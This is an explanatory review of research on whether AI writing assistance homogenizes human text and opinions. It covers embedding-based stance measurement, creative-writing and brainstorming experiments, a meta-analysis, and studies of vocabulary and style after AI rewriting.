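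The correct answers also depend on GPT-4o, because no participant voted on the rewritten statements. In the triplet about religion, the match omits the demand that something be legal. Someone could oppose legalizing it and still want secular legislation, so the match's lower score may be partly justified. Flaws like this could explain some of the errors, but they could hardly explain an accuracy as low as 6.3 per cent.

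### Valid until a model changes the wording

A researcher who tested one of these encoders on ordinary comments would find that similarity predicts approval, and might reasonably use it to measure variety of opinion. The test depends on people who share an opinion using similar words. A writing assistant can remove that connection because it changes the wording of everyone who uses it.

Similarity scores can then mislead in the same two ways as phrase counts did for the ten letters about a street. Stock phrases shared by both sides raise the wording term, which looks like a loss of viewpoints. When opponents change sides, the stance term rises, but more varied wording can cancel out that rise and hide the loss of viewpoints.

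Suppose, using the made-up numbers from the religion example, that the stance term is +0.05 for any two people who agree and −0.05 for any two who disagree. In a large set of letters, with 80 per cent for a proposal and 20 per cent against, the stance terms average 0.018. If the opponents disappear, the average rises by 0.032, to 0.05. By comparison, the wording terms of the two rewrites of the statement about religion differed by 0.15. A small change in how much phrasing people share could therefore hide the loss of a sizeable minority.

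Blair and colleagues did not test comments that people had written with a model's help. Such comments probably fall between natural and hard triplets, since an assistant makes texts more alike without copying one resident's letter and reversing it for another. It is not known how reliable similarity scores are for assisted comments, and their reliability can't be inferred from accuracy on unassisted ones.

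### Differences of form and of content

Tevet and Berant (2021) distinguished diversity of form (wording) from diversity of content (meaning). Guo and colleagues credit them with the first systematic evaluation of diversity measures for generated text. They turned any score for the similarity of two sentences into a diversity measure by averaging it over all pairs and taking the inverse. They used scores that count shared n-grams for form and embeddings for content, among other methods.

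To test the measures, they needed sets of texts whose diversity they already knew. According to Su and colleagues, they obtained some by changing a model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, and others by asking crowd workers to write more or less diverse sets. They found a notable gap between automatic measures and human judgement, but people also struggle to assess the diversity of sets with more than ten sentences.

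Tevet and Berant also observed that temperature tends to alter the form of a text more than its meaning, so a measure that rises with temperature may reflect only form. Guo and colleagues likewise found that raising the temperature made the vocabulary of stories by six language models more varied but did not consistently change the variety of meanings.

Guo and colleagues also measured how strongly diversity of vocabulary (lexical), meaning (semantic) and sentence structure (syntactic) correlate. To measure syntactic diversity, a program draws a tree for each sentence showing which word depends on which, then averages the distance between the trees. Across their models and tasks, the correlation was 0.13 between lexical and syntactic diversity, 0.55 between syntactic and semantic diversity, and, as mentioned earlier, −0.14 between lexical and semantic diversity. Even the strongest correlation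 is modest, since 0.55 means that one measure accounts for about 30 per cent of the variation in the other.

Texts by people differ in similar ways. Guo and colleagues examined five kinds of human text. Everyday dialogues scripted for learners of English had the least varied vocabulary but the most varied sentence structures. News summaries were limited in vocabulary and sentence structure but covered the widest range of meanings.

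These correlations come from comparing whole tasks and models. All three kinds of diversity could still fall together when the same people begin to write with an assistant, much as words and key points did in Padmakumar and He's experiment, but the correlations mean that this can't be assumed. None of the three measures records positions, so even a perfect correlation between them would leave viewpoint diversity unmeasured.

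### Retraining the encoder

Blair and colleagues tried two ways of making embeddings reflect opinions. They first retrained the encoder on hard triplets. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write five opinions, from strongly in favour to strongly against, on each of 2,000 political and social issues. GPT-4o then turned a sample of these opinions into the triplets. None of the training material came from the 11 datasets.

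In training, the encoder adjusts its embeddings to reduce a loss on each triplet:

loss = log(1 + exp(−(m_S + λ m_W))).

Here m_S is the margin by which stance favours the match, m_W is the margin by which wording favours it, and λ is the weight on wording, which is 1 for the ordinary cosine. In the made-up example, m_S is 0.10 and m_W is −0.15, so the match scores higher than the distractor when λ is below two thirds. Blair and colleagues prove more generally that if wording favours the distractor on average, with the stance parts held fixed, then every λ that is at least 0 and below 1 gives a lower expected loss than the ordinary cosine.

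Training for too long could push the weight below zero. This would reduce the loss further, but similar phrasing would then count as a sign of disagreement in the embedding. Blair and colleagues therefore stopped early, after 46 steps on 750 triplets for sentence-T5-XL.

This raised sentence-T5-XL's accuracy on hard triplets from 48.3 to 80.0 per cent, and e5-large-v2's to 78.7 per cent. The other two encoders remained well below chance, with BGE-large at 32.8 per cent and all-mpnet-base at 27.4 per cent. On natural triplets, the gains were between 0.8 and 3.4 points. With sentence-T5-XL, accuracy improved for 52 per cent of the participants in the test data and fell for 31 per cent.

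Familiarity with GPT-4o's style of rewriting may explain some of the improvement on hard triplets, since GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test triplets, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. Accuracy was about the same, 80.3 per cent, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the training triplets instead.

### Learning the stance directions from votes

The second repair leaves the encoder unchanged and uses votes to find the directions that matter for a particular topic. A linear map L reduces each embedding to 20 numbers, and the predicted approval of a statement depends on its distance from the participant's own text after this reduction:

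U = −‖L(a) − L(x)‖².

Blair and colleagues fitted L separately for each dataset, using some participants' votes, and tested it on others.

| sentence-T5-XL | Natural triplets | Hard triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| Retrained on hard triplets | 68.6% | 80.0% |
| Projection learned from votes | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Both | 78.0% | 87.4% |

The projection did well on hard triplets even though it was fitted without any. The original embeddings must therefore have contained information about stance, but other information dominated their cosine similarity. In the example about religion, the retrained encoder scores the match only slightly higher than the distractor (0.81 and 0.79). After the projection, the match scores 0.99 and the distractor −0.74.

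The projection needs votes on the topic, but about 50 triplets were enough for it to outperform the retrained encoder on natural comments. Deliberation platforms already have such votes, while a researcher studying essays or web pages would usually have to collect people's judgements first.

Some errors can't be fixed by any embedding, because the participant's text contains too little information to show what they would think of the other statements. GPT-4o sorted 913 of the retrained encoder's mistakes by apparent cause and attributed 61 per cent to similar wording and another 20 per cent to this lack of information. Among the errors from Bowling Green, where comments are short, it attributed 73 per cent to lack of information.

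Predicting votes is also different from measuring diversity. Triplets test only whether one participant's preferences are in the right order, whereas averaging distances assumes that a distance of 0.3 means the same thing for every pair of people. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish this. Some of their additional results are encouraging, though. In one abortion survey, the correlation between similarity and people's ratings rose from 0.42 with the original encoder to 0.54 after retraining and 0.72 with the projection.

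Grouping Remesh participants by the similarity of their comments gave weaker results. People agreed with comments from their own group more often than with comments from other groups, by 5.6 percentage points with the original embeddings and 6.7 points with the retrained encoder. Counting clusters in either kind of embedding would be a poor way to count opinions.

### Gains on stance, losses on topic

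In Blair and colleagues' tests, all the statements in a triplet concern the same topic, so the tests can't show whether an encoder that has become better at stance has become worse at telling topics apart. Sparacino and colleagues found that this can happen in a search task where the query combines a claim with an instruction, such as to find arguments that support the claim. A result can be wrong because it takes the other side or concerns a different claim.

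Before training, encoders mostly found text on the right topic but often did not follow the instruction about which side to retrieve. On one collection of arguments, 41.1 per cent of the results from the encoder Instructor-XL were on topic but on the wrong side. Sparacino and colleagues then trained it to rank arguments on the requested side above opposing arguments about the same claim. The share on the wrong side fell to 17.5 per cent, but the share on the requested side of a different claim rose from 2.7 to 10.1 per cent. They call this loss of accuracy on the subject "topical collapse".

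To look for the cause, they removed one word at a time from the queries and recorded how much the similarity scores changed. In the largest encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, words in the claim accounted for 75 per cent of the total change before training. After training, they accounted for 64 per cent, and words in the instruction accounted for the other 36 per cent.

Sparacino and colleagues tried to restore the balance by adding arguments about other claims to the examples the encoder learned to reject. With Instructor-XL, results about the wrong claim fell to 5.1 per cent, but results on the wrong side rose back to 31.4 per cent. Only the Qwen encoder improved on topic while keeping most of its gain on stance. It did best when the training data also included artificial opposing arguments worded almost the same as the originals, much like the hard triplets. With this data, its share of results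 about the wrong claim fell from 11.7 to 7.8 per cent.

The trade-off may be smaller when measuring diversity, because comparing two comments differs from running a search query with an instruction. It is still a reason to check how well a stance-aware encoder captures topic before using it to measure both topic and stance. A researcher who wants to know whether letters have lost arguments as well as positions may do better with two separate scores, or with labels.

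A single score for stance also hides partial agreement. *From Argumentation to Deliberation* (Plenz, Heinisch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two people arguing about whether to ban animal hunting. One supports hunting for food and the other opposes it, but both oppose trophy hunting and care about sustainability. Plenz and colleagues therefore record a separate stance of −1, 0 or 1 on each aspect of an issue. The projection's accuracy was also lower with a single dimension and rose until there were about 20, which suggests that one line from "for" to "against" does not describe these participants' opinions well. If an assistant led everyone in the hunting debate to leave out trophy hunting, the overall count for and against a ban could stay the same, even though the discussion would no longer include the one practice that both sides oppose.

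## Short stories and brainstorming with AI-supplied ideas

In Padmakumar and He's experiment, the models supplied finished sentences. A model can also supply only an idea, which the writer puts into their own words. The wording could then stay as varied as before while the ideas become more alike.

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested how AI-supplied ideas affect short stories. They asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on a different planet. Of these, 95 worked alone, 100 could ask OpenAI's GPT-4 for one idea, and 98 could ask for up to five. The researchers assigned both the topic and the number of ideas at random.

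Each idea was a three-sentence plot summary that writers couldn't paste into their stories. They also couldn't change the request the software sent to GPT-4, which was the same for everyone with the same topic. Most writers, 82 of the 100 and 93 of the 98, asked for at least one idea.

Another 600 people rated the stories on nine-point scales before learning which writers had access to AI. Novelty ratings were 5.4 per cent higher for writers who could get one AI idea than for those who wrote alone, and 8.1 per cent higher for those who could get five. Usefulness ratings, which covered suitability for the audience and the prospect of publication, were 3.7 and 9.0 per cent higher respectively. The gains were mainly among writers who had done poorly on a creativity test, which asks for ten words that differ from each other as much as possible, while the best scorers gained little.

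But the stories were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser compared each story's embedding with the average embedding of all the other stories in the same condition and multiplied the cosine by 100. Compared with stories written without AI, this score was 0.871 points higher when writers could get one idea (p < 0.001) and 0.718 points higher when they could get up to five (p = 0.003), so having several ideas to choose from did little to prevent the loss of diversity.

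### What the 10.7 per cent refers to

Doshi and Hauser also express these two increases as 10.7 and 8.9 per cent of the gap between the highest and lowest similarity scores among stories people wrote alone. That gap was 8.10 points, so an increase of 0.871 points is 10.7 per cent of it, but this doesn't mean the stories became 10.7 per cent more similar. As a percentage of the average score, the increase would be only about 1 per cent if that average is between 80 and 95.

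The percentages for novelty, by contrast, are relative to the average rating. In the group with up to five ideas, novelty rose by 8.1 per cent and similarity by 8.9 per cent, but these figures can't be compared because they have different bases.

A range is an unstable base because it depends only on the most and least typical stories. If one very odd story had widened the range to 12 points, the same increase of 0.871 would have been 7.3 per cent. The average isn't a good base either, since the embeddings of these stories are close together to begin with, and even a considerable loss of variety might change the average only slightly. The experiment is good evidence that the stories converged, but its percentages don't measure how many kinds of plot were lost.

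To find out why the stories converged, Doshi and Hauser compared each one with an idea from GPT-4. They used the first idea the writer had received or, if the writer hadn't asked for any, a random idea on the same topic. The average similarity was 82.85 for people working alone and 4.29 points higher for writers who could get one idea. Writers therefore stayed fairly close to the idea they saw. If GPT-4's ideas resemble each other, stories based on them will too.

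The ideas may have been alike partly because everyone with the same topic used the same prompt. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) describes an extension of the experiment in which a model wrote 300 plots in the roles of ten personas. An embedding analysis confirmed that the plots were diverse, and people then wrote stories with or without them. The paper concludes that the loss of diversity may come from deploying a model the same way for everyone rather than from an inherent limit of the technology.

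### Counting the ideas

Another approach is to count how many ideas are distinct. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch did this in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025), using data from earlier experiments by Lee and Chung. Each participant had submitted one idea, such as a gift or a new use for a household item, with or without ChatGPT's help.

One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. The Mack Institute, where two of the three authors work, reports in its summary *New in Nature* that 94 per cent of the ideas from ChatGPT users shared concepts with other ideas. Nine people independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". All the ideas from people without ChatGPT were unique. But outside help doesn't always narrow ideas. Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that people who combined their own ideas with web searches produced the most distinct concepts.

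When 94 per cent of ideas overlap, the number of distinct ideas depends on how many groups the overlapping ideas form, so the overlap does not equal a 94 per cent loss of diversity. Suppose 50 people submit one idea each and 47 of the ideas overlap with at least one other. The set contains five distinct ideas if the 47 fall into two groups, and 23 if they fall into 20 groups. The share of overlapping ideas also tends to grow with the number of participants, because each new idea has more chances of matching an old one.

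The toy is also an especially striking example. Across five experiments, ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 statistical comparisons. With an average of nine comparisons per experiment, many must use the same ideas, so the 37 results aren't all independent. They do suggest that the loss of diversity isn't limited to one task.

### The average over 19 studies

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies in a meta-analysis, *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, to find out how general the effect is. They used a three-level model to account for the tendency of results from the same study to resemble each other. They found a small but statistically significant homogenization of meaning, which publication bias did not explain.

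A conference version of the meta-analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives an average effect of d = 0.334, so work produced with AI was more alike by about a third of a standard deviation. If the similarity scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, there is about a 59% chance, compared with 50% if there were no effect, that a random AI-assisted text is closer to the others in its group than a random unassisted text is to the others in its own.

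Homogenization depends on the task. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) explains that de Rooij and Biskjaer sorted the studies into four groups: idea generation, divergent thinking, writing and visual art. They found the strongest homogenization in idea generation, where people look for solutions to a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. It was weaker in divergent thinking, where tasks are more open-ended, such as listing creative uses for a paperclip. They found no strong evidence of differences among the other three groups.

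De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that people's ideas remain more alike after they stop using AI, and that essays and artworks outside the laboratory have become slightly less diverse. Both findings are tentative because they come from only a few studies.

### When AI ideas add variety

The largest piece of contrary evidence here comes from *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024), which asked more than 800 volunteers from over 40 countries to think of a creative use for a tyre, a pair of trousers, a shoe, a table or a bottle. Participants first saw a set of examples containing no, few or many ideas from ChatGPT. Only some sets labelled the AI ideas.

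The human examples were the most recent ideas from earlier participants in the same condition, so each condition developed its own chain of ideas, in which one person's answer could influence the next person's. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured diversity as the median distance between the embeddings of the ideas in a set.

Ashkinaze and colleagues found that people who saw many AI examples produced more diverse sets of ideas than people who saw none, and that this diversity also grew faster along the chain. Seeing only a few AI examples had no such effect. The ideas didn't score higher on an automatic rating of originality, and labelling had no overall effect.

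This result seems to contradict Doshi and Hauser's, possibly because the comparison groups differ. Doshi and Hauser compared writers who got AI ideas with writers who got none. Ashkinaze and colleagues replaced examples from other people with AI examples, and seeing other people's ideas can also make answers alike. AI ideas could easily narrow people's thinking compared with no examples and broaden it compared with the last few answers from other participants.

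People also used the ideas differently. Doshi and Hauser's writers requested a plot in order to write a story. Ashkinaze and colleagues studied what they call passive exposure, in which participants see AI ideas without asking for them or being told to use them. Someone who is asked for a creative use of a tyre may even avoid the uses they have just read.

Another experiment suggests that diversity can grow when people and AI systems influence each other over time. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) compared networks made up of people, AI agents or both. The AI-only networks started with the most diverse stories, but their diversity fell by 0.034 on an embedding-based measure. The mixed networks started about as diverse as the human-only ones, gained 0.098 and ended with the most diverse stories.

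All of these diversity scores have the weaknesses of embeddings, but those weaknesses affect the gains in diversity as much as the losses, so they aren't a reason to believe one side over the other.

### Rewarding originality

In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) gave some participants a reason to differ from each other, which experiments often don't do. In the first study, 200 people wrote a short story of 250 to 350 words. In the second, 400 people wrote a product pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera with given features. Half of the participants in each study could use GPT-5 Mini freely as they wrote. Within each half, some participants expected a bonus for being more original than others, and some expected one for meeting a standard of technical quality.

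The story writers planned their plots before they had access to the model, so any homogenization in their stories came from the writing stage rather than from ideas the model supplied at the start. But writers with access could still ask for whole stories, and 91 per cent of them requested at least one complete draft.

Jo and Raghavan used several measures of wording and seven encoders, four of them general-purpose and three that are meant to capture style or might capture it. They averaged the similarity between texts in the same group and, unlike Padmakumar and He, used significance tests that account for the overlap between people's scores. The table shows how much more similar the final texts were with AI than without it on selected measures. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

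| Measure | Stories, originality rewarded | Stories, quality rewarded | Pitches, originality rewarded | Pitches, quality rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L12 (general) | 0.043* | 0.062* | 0.030 | 0.117* |
| Qwen3-Embedding (general) | −0.005 | 0.027* | 0.034* | 0.106* |
| Style-Embedding (style) | −0.033 | 0.164* | 0.186* | 0.202* |
| STAR (style) | 0.059* | 0.067* | 0.052* | 0.072* |
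| Rouge-L (wording) | −0.003 | 0.002 | 0.034* | 0.064* |
| Unique words and two-word phrases (sign reversed) | −0.095 | −0.083 | −0.010 | 0.003 |

The measures agree most on pitches written for a quality bonus, where the general encoders, two of the three style encoders and Rouge-L all show homogenization. They agree least on stories. Most encoders show that AI made the stories more alike, but none of the wording measures does, and the count of unique phrases suggests more variety. The two style encoders in the table also give conflicting results for stories written for an originality bonus.

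The increase in unique phrases may only mean that single stories repeated themselves less, since Rouge-L, which compares one text with another, hardly changed.

Editing explains part of the disagreement. The model's first full drafts were much more alike than stories by people working alone, by 0.196 to 0.221 on the embedding model all-MiniLM-L12, and were also more alike on most measures of wording. After editing, the difference in wording had almost disappeared, but 20 to 32 per cent of the difference on all-MiniLM-L12 remained. Jo and Raghavan conclude that people varied the phrasing but left more of the similarity in narrative structure and style. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose a similar split between varied wording and converging ideas, and test it on college admissions essays by 372,793 applicants.

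In the pitches, the reward for originality made a large difference. To measure it, Jo and Raghavan calculate

ρ = 1 − Δ_O / Δ_T,

where Δ_O is the increase in similarity due to AI when originality is rewarded and Δ_T is the increase when technical quality is rewarded. With all-MiniLM-L12, ρ is 1 − 0.030 / 0.117, so the reward offset 74 per cent of the homogenization. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, at plus or minus 35 points. The other general encoders give figures between 66 and 79 per cent. For Style-Embedding and STAR, the estimates are only 8 and 28 per cent, and both are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The stories also leaned towards more diversity with the originality bonus on most encoders, but not significantly.

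People rewarded for originality kept using the model but copied less from it. In the median pitch, 67 per cent of the three-word phrases came from the model when originality was rewarded, compared with 87 per cent when quality was rewarded. People chose how much to copy, so this doesn't prove that copying less caused the gain in diversity.

The two bonuses also differed in more than their goals, since only the most original participants could win the first, while everyone who met the quality standard could earn the second. The standard for pitches also rewarded stating the camera's features, which could make texts more alike. But the standard alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because people working without AI wrote pitches with about the same diversity of content under both bonuses, as measured by the general encoders. The model may have followed the standard more uniformly than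 people did.

### Plots, products and opinions

The Mack Institute summary first describes a loss of ideas, then a loss of "perspectives", and quotes the researchers' hope for a "mosaic of unique perspectives" in brainstorming. But a toy made from a brick and a fan isn't a perspective on anything that people disagree about. Nine inventors of the same castle could hold nine different opinions on any public question, so the variety of toys people invent doesn't measure the variety of their viewpoints.

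AI-supplied ideas may have a similar effect on opinions. People who asked a model for a plot stayed close to it, and people who ask for an argument may do the same. The meta-analysis found the strongest homogenization when people looked for solutions to a defined problem, which is what a council often asks residents to do. If a model gave every resident the same three suggestions for a car-free street, the council would probably receive fewer distinct proposals.

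AI-supplied ideas could narrow the range of plots more than the range of positions people take, because people may already have a firm view on an issue. A person told to write any story they like about the jungle has little at stake in the plot and no reason to reject a good suggestion. A shopkeeper who expects a proposal to drive away customers already has a position and is likely to notice if a suggestion contradicts it. The people deciding on the proposal would therefore not necessarily hear from fewer opponents.

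The reasons people give are probably more open to a model's influence than the side they take. Many residents know which side they are on before they have thought of more than one argument, and thinking of more is much like brainstorming. The shopkeeper might accept a model's point about deliveries and never mention the elderly customers who can't walk far. The number of opponents would stay the same, but one of their reasons would be lost. None of these experiments tested this, because none asked participants for a position.

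An experiment that measured loss of viewpoint diversity would have to record what people think before they see any suggestions, then count both the positions and the reasons in what they write. It would also need two unassisted groups. If every idea in the first group is unique, as with the toy, a second group working alone might also repeat few of them. Finding few of the first group's ideas in AI-assisted texts would therefore be evidence of a loss only if the second unassisted group repeated more of them.

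## Vocabulary, style and cultural detail in text that AI rewrites or completes

A model that polishes a draft changes the writer's words, whereas a writer who only gets an idea from a model still has to find the words. Polishing does not necessarily shrink people's vocabulary, because text from recent models often has a richer vocabulary than text by people. However, a set of texts can grow more alike even while the vocabulary of each one becomes richer.

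Suppose three residents write letters with MTLD scores of 40, 80 and 120, and a model's revisions change the scores to 110, 115 and 120. The average rises from 80 to 115, but the gap between the lowest and highest scores shrinks from 80 points to 10.

### Richer texts with less spread

Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, gave 240 people and four ChatGPT models the same essay question, whether it is better to know a little about many subjects than to specialize in one. The people came from an online panel. Their education ranged from high school to a doctorate, and half were native speakers of English. Each model answered the question 30 times, for a total of 120 texts.

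The average MATTR (moving-average type-token ratio) was 42.99 for the models and 38.49 for the people. Kendro and colleagues used a window of 50 words and counted "shop" and "shops" as the same word, so the scores appear to mean that the models used about 43 different words in every 50 and the people used 38 or 39.

The models' texts were also much longer, averaging 466 words against 273 for the people's. That helps explain why they contained more different words (249 against 131), but MATTR corrects for length. Dividing these averages gives an ordinary type-token ratio of about 0.53 for the models and 0.48 for the people, even though that measure penalizes long texts. Haste may explain part of the gap, since the participants earned a flat fee and had a reason to finish quickly.

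The scores also varied much less within each model than among people:

| Writer | Average MATTR | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 240 people | 38.49 | 1.89 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 41.28 | 0.57 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 41.52 | 0.64 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 44.18 | 0.81 |
| ChatGPT-o4 mini | 44.97 | 0.63 |
| All four models together | 42.99 | 1.75 |

The texts from any one model had only 9 to 18 per cent of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the human essays. Texts from all four models together varied nearly as much as the human essays, because the models differed from one another. A class in which everyone uses the same model could therefore lose more variety than a class that uses several. Texts from the two newest models were the furthest from the human average, so newer models don't necessarily write more like people.

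Two studies that Kendro and colleagues cite suggest that something similar has happened in research abstracts. Bao and colleagues (2025) found that abstracts by native and non-native speakers of English had become more alike in vocabulary complexity since generative AI became available. Lin and colleagues (2025) found a marked increase in lexical diversity in abstracts by non-native speakers. If the two groups are becoming more alike because non-native speakers are catching up, many individual writers are using a more varied vocabulary even as the difference between the groups shrinks.

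### Students who write with a model

Essays that students write with a model's help also tend to score higher on vocabulary, although the evidence is weaker. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 24 American college students to three groups of eight. One group wrote alone, one could send Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash up to three requests for short answers, and one could use it without limit.

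Christenson and colleagues measured vocabulary with the root type-token ratio, which divides the number of different words by the square root of the total number of words. The ratio rose with access to the model, but the study had so few students that they don't claim the difference is statistically significant.

| | No model | Three requests | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 329 | 439 | 383 |
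| Root type-token ratio | 8.96 | 9.44 | 9.56 |
| Ordinary type-token ratio implied by these averages | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

The students with a model also wrote longer essays, which may explain their higher root ratio. Christenson and colleagues describe that ratio as stable across lengths, but in essays this short it tends to rise with length, while the ordinary ratio tends to fall. Converting the reported averages to the ordinary ratio removes the apparent gain, so it isn't clear that these students used a more varied vocabulary for the length of their essays.

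In *The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (2026), Susanto, Woo and colleagues compared older models with newer ones, using compositions by 90 secondary pupils in Hong Kong who were learning English. The first 44 pupils wrote with models from before ChatGPT, such as GPT-2, which usually produced one or a few sentences at a time. The other 46 could choose among much more capable chatbots. The second group's compositions scored higher on MTLD, a measure of lexical diversity.

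The models may not explain the difference between the groups, because the first group wrote stories and the second wrote feature articles. No group worked without AI, so the comparison can't show how help from a model affects a pupil's own vocabulary. It is also unclear which pupils gained, because Susanto and colleagues attribute the gain in lexical diversity to weaker pupils in their summary, but in their results the gain is largest among the top third.

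Another of their results hints at convergence. Among pupils with the newer models, teachers' marks differed widely, but strong and weak compositions had about the same readability scores, which gauge a text's sophistication from features like word and sentence length.

### Favoured words and lost variety

A model can also change which words people use without changing how many different words they use. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* that much earlier research tracked particular words that became more common as people began to use language models. Such words help estimate how many texts a model has influenced, but they don't show whether variety has fallen.

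When a model makes a word more common, the variety of words across a set of texts can stay the same, fall or rise. Suppose ten residents each write a letter that uses one adjective for a problem, and a model replaces that adjective with "crucial" in every letter it revises. If all ten wrote "important" and the model revises every letter, the number of different adjectives stays at one. If the residents used five adjectives, each in two letters, and the model revises every letter, the number falls from five to one. If all ten wrote "important" but the model revises only five of the letters, the number rises from one to two.

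Testing whether variety falls requires comparing whole sets of texts. Sourati and colleagues did this in three studies, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, that used seven datasets and more than 880,000 texts.

They scored each text for complexity using five features. Four concern vocabulary: the type-token ratio, the entropy of the words, the chance that two words picked at random are the same, and the number of words that occur only once. The fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words in a sentence. They then calculated the variance of these scores across texts.

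A low variance means that the texts are about equally complex. They may still have no phrases in common, so this is a different kind of homogenization from the kind measured by shared n-grams. Some of the features depend on length, so variance could fall partly because a model makes texts more similar in length.

### Before and after ChatGPT

In the first study, Sourati and colleagues looked for a change after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They analyzed 318,490 stories from a Reddit forum for creative writing, 379,583 local news articles from the website Patch and 80,238 abstracts of computer-science preprints. They calculated the variance for each month from January 2018 and used Binoculars, a program that flags text whose wording is unusually predictable, to estimate the share of AI-written texts.

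In all three sources, the trend in variance turned further downwards after the release. Variance in the abstracts was already falling, but it then fell more than twice as fast. Average complexity rose over the same period, much as in the example of the three letters.

It is less certain that AI caused the change. Sourati and colleagues used Granger tests, which check whether past values of one series help predict another better than its own past values alone. The estimated share of AI text helped predict the variance of the Reddit stories and the abstracts, but not of the news articles, even though the news articles were the only source with a significant immediate drop when ChatGPT appeared.

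The Reddit test also used 20 months of past values, but ChatGPT had been public for only 24 months when the data ended, so the test had little data to work with. The test cannot rule out that something else influenced both series, such as a change in who posts stories.

### The same texts after rewriting

Sourati and colleagues avoided these problems with a controlled comparison. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. They tried 12 instructions, such as to rephrase the text, make it more concise or improve its grammar. The next table gives the change in variance for the two instructions they report in most detail, calculated from their rounded figures. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

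| | Abstracts, rephrase | Abstracts, grammar | Stories, rephrase | Stories, grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | −21%* | −18%* | −16% | −24%* |
| GPT-3.5 | −22%* | −21%* | −31%* | −25%* |
| Llama 3 70B | −29%* | +23% | −51%* | −24%* |

Ten of the 12 cases show significant reductions. Sourati and colleagues summarize these as 21 to 50 per cent, although one in the table is smaller, at about 18 per cent. Llama's grammar corrections seem to have made the abstracts more varied, but that increase isn't significant.

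Because variance is a squared quantity, a fall of 21 per cent in variance reduces the typical distance from the average by only 11 per cent, and a fall of 50 per cent reduces it by 29 per cent. These falls in variance were measured on these 2,000 texts, not on the 880,000 in the headline figure, most of which were used to study monthly trends.

The models rewrote each text in a single step, and nobody reviewed the result. The effect may be smaller when writers check the text themselves. In Jo and Raghavan's experiment with stories, people's edits removed most of the similarity in wording that the model's drafts had introduced.

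### The claim that content survives

According to a Nature Asia press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the research shows that language models make styles more similar without changing the overall meaning. The main evidence about meaning is the cosine similarity between each original and its rewrite, which was above 0.95 in 87 per cent of cases. Sourati and colleagues calculated it with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 encoder.

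The first difficulty is that this compares each rewrite only with its own original. If the embeddings of two letters are 30 degrees apart, their similarity is 0.87. If a model moves each one 15 degrees towards the other, the difference between them disappears, but each rewrite still has a similarity of 0.97 with its original, so both pass the 0.95 mark.

A high score also doesn't guarantee that a text kept its position, since encoders in the hard-triplet test often placed a reversed opinion closer to the original than they placed a faithful paraphrase. A score of 0.95 is hard to interpret without knowing what score the same encoder gives two unrelated stories.

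Four of the authors also compared 20 Reddit stories with their rewrites, using a three-point scale whose top mark allowed "minor differences". The average was 2.97, which suggests that the models usually retold the same story. But 20 pairs are too few to rule out an occasional serious change, and stories, unlike a letter to a council, have no position to preserve.

Small details can disappear even from a faithful rewrite. Sourati and colleagues print several versions of a scene in which the narrator is tied up. Most mention leather straps, wrists, legs and a wooden chair. When asked for concision, GPT-3.5 kept only the straps and a chair. The plot is the same, and the omission hardly matters in a thriller. In a response to a council consultation, a similar cut could turn "deliveries to the pharmacy before nine" into "deliveries", and the council would no longer learn which shop needs an exception.

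The three models are several generations old as of 2026. Newer ones may more carefully follow an instruction to preserve meaning, or they may change more of the text, so the results don't establish how well current models preserve content. Other experiments have found that a model's edits can reverse an essay's conclusion.

### Traces of the author

In the second study, Sourati and colleagues indirectly tested what rewriting removes. They used student essays, reactions to news stories, Facebook posts and speeches in the US Congress, all by people whose personal traits they knew from questionnaires or public records. They trained classifiers to predict those traits from the original texts, then applied the same classifiers to the rewrites.

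They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of a group's members that a classifier finds with how often it is right when it assigns someone to that group. The average drop was about 0.06, where a perfect score is 1. The classifiers were not very accurate to begin with, so even a small drop could remove much of their lead over random guessing. The last column gives the drop as a share of that original lead.

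| Trait | Random guessing | Originals | Rewrites | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.244 | 0.351 | 0.260 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.578 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.541 | 0.657 | 0.603 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.490 | 0.664 | 0.591 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.514 | 0.658 | 0.602 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.495 | 0.694 | 0.623 | 36% |

Rewriting therefore removed between a third and a half of the usable signal for most traits, and nearly all of it for age. The classifiers were trained only on the original texts, however. One trained on rewrites might find other clues, so some of the signal may have changed form rather than disappeared.

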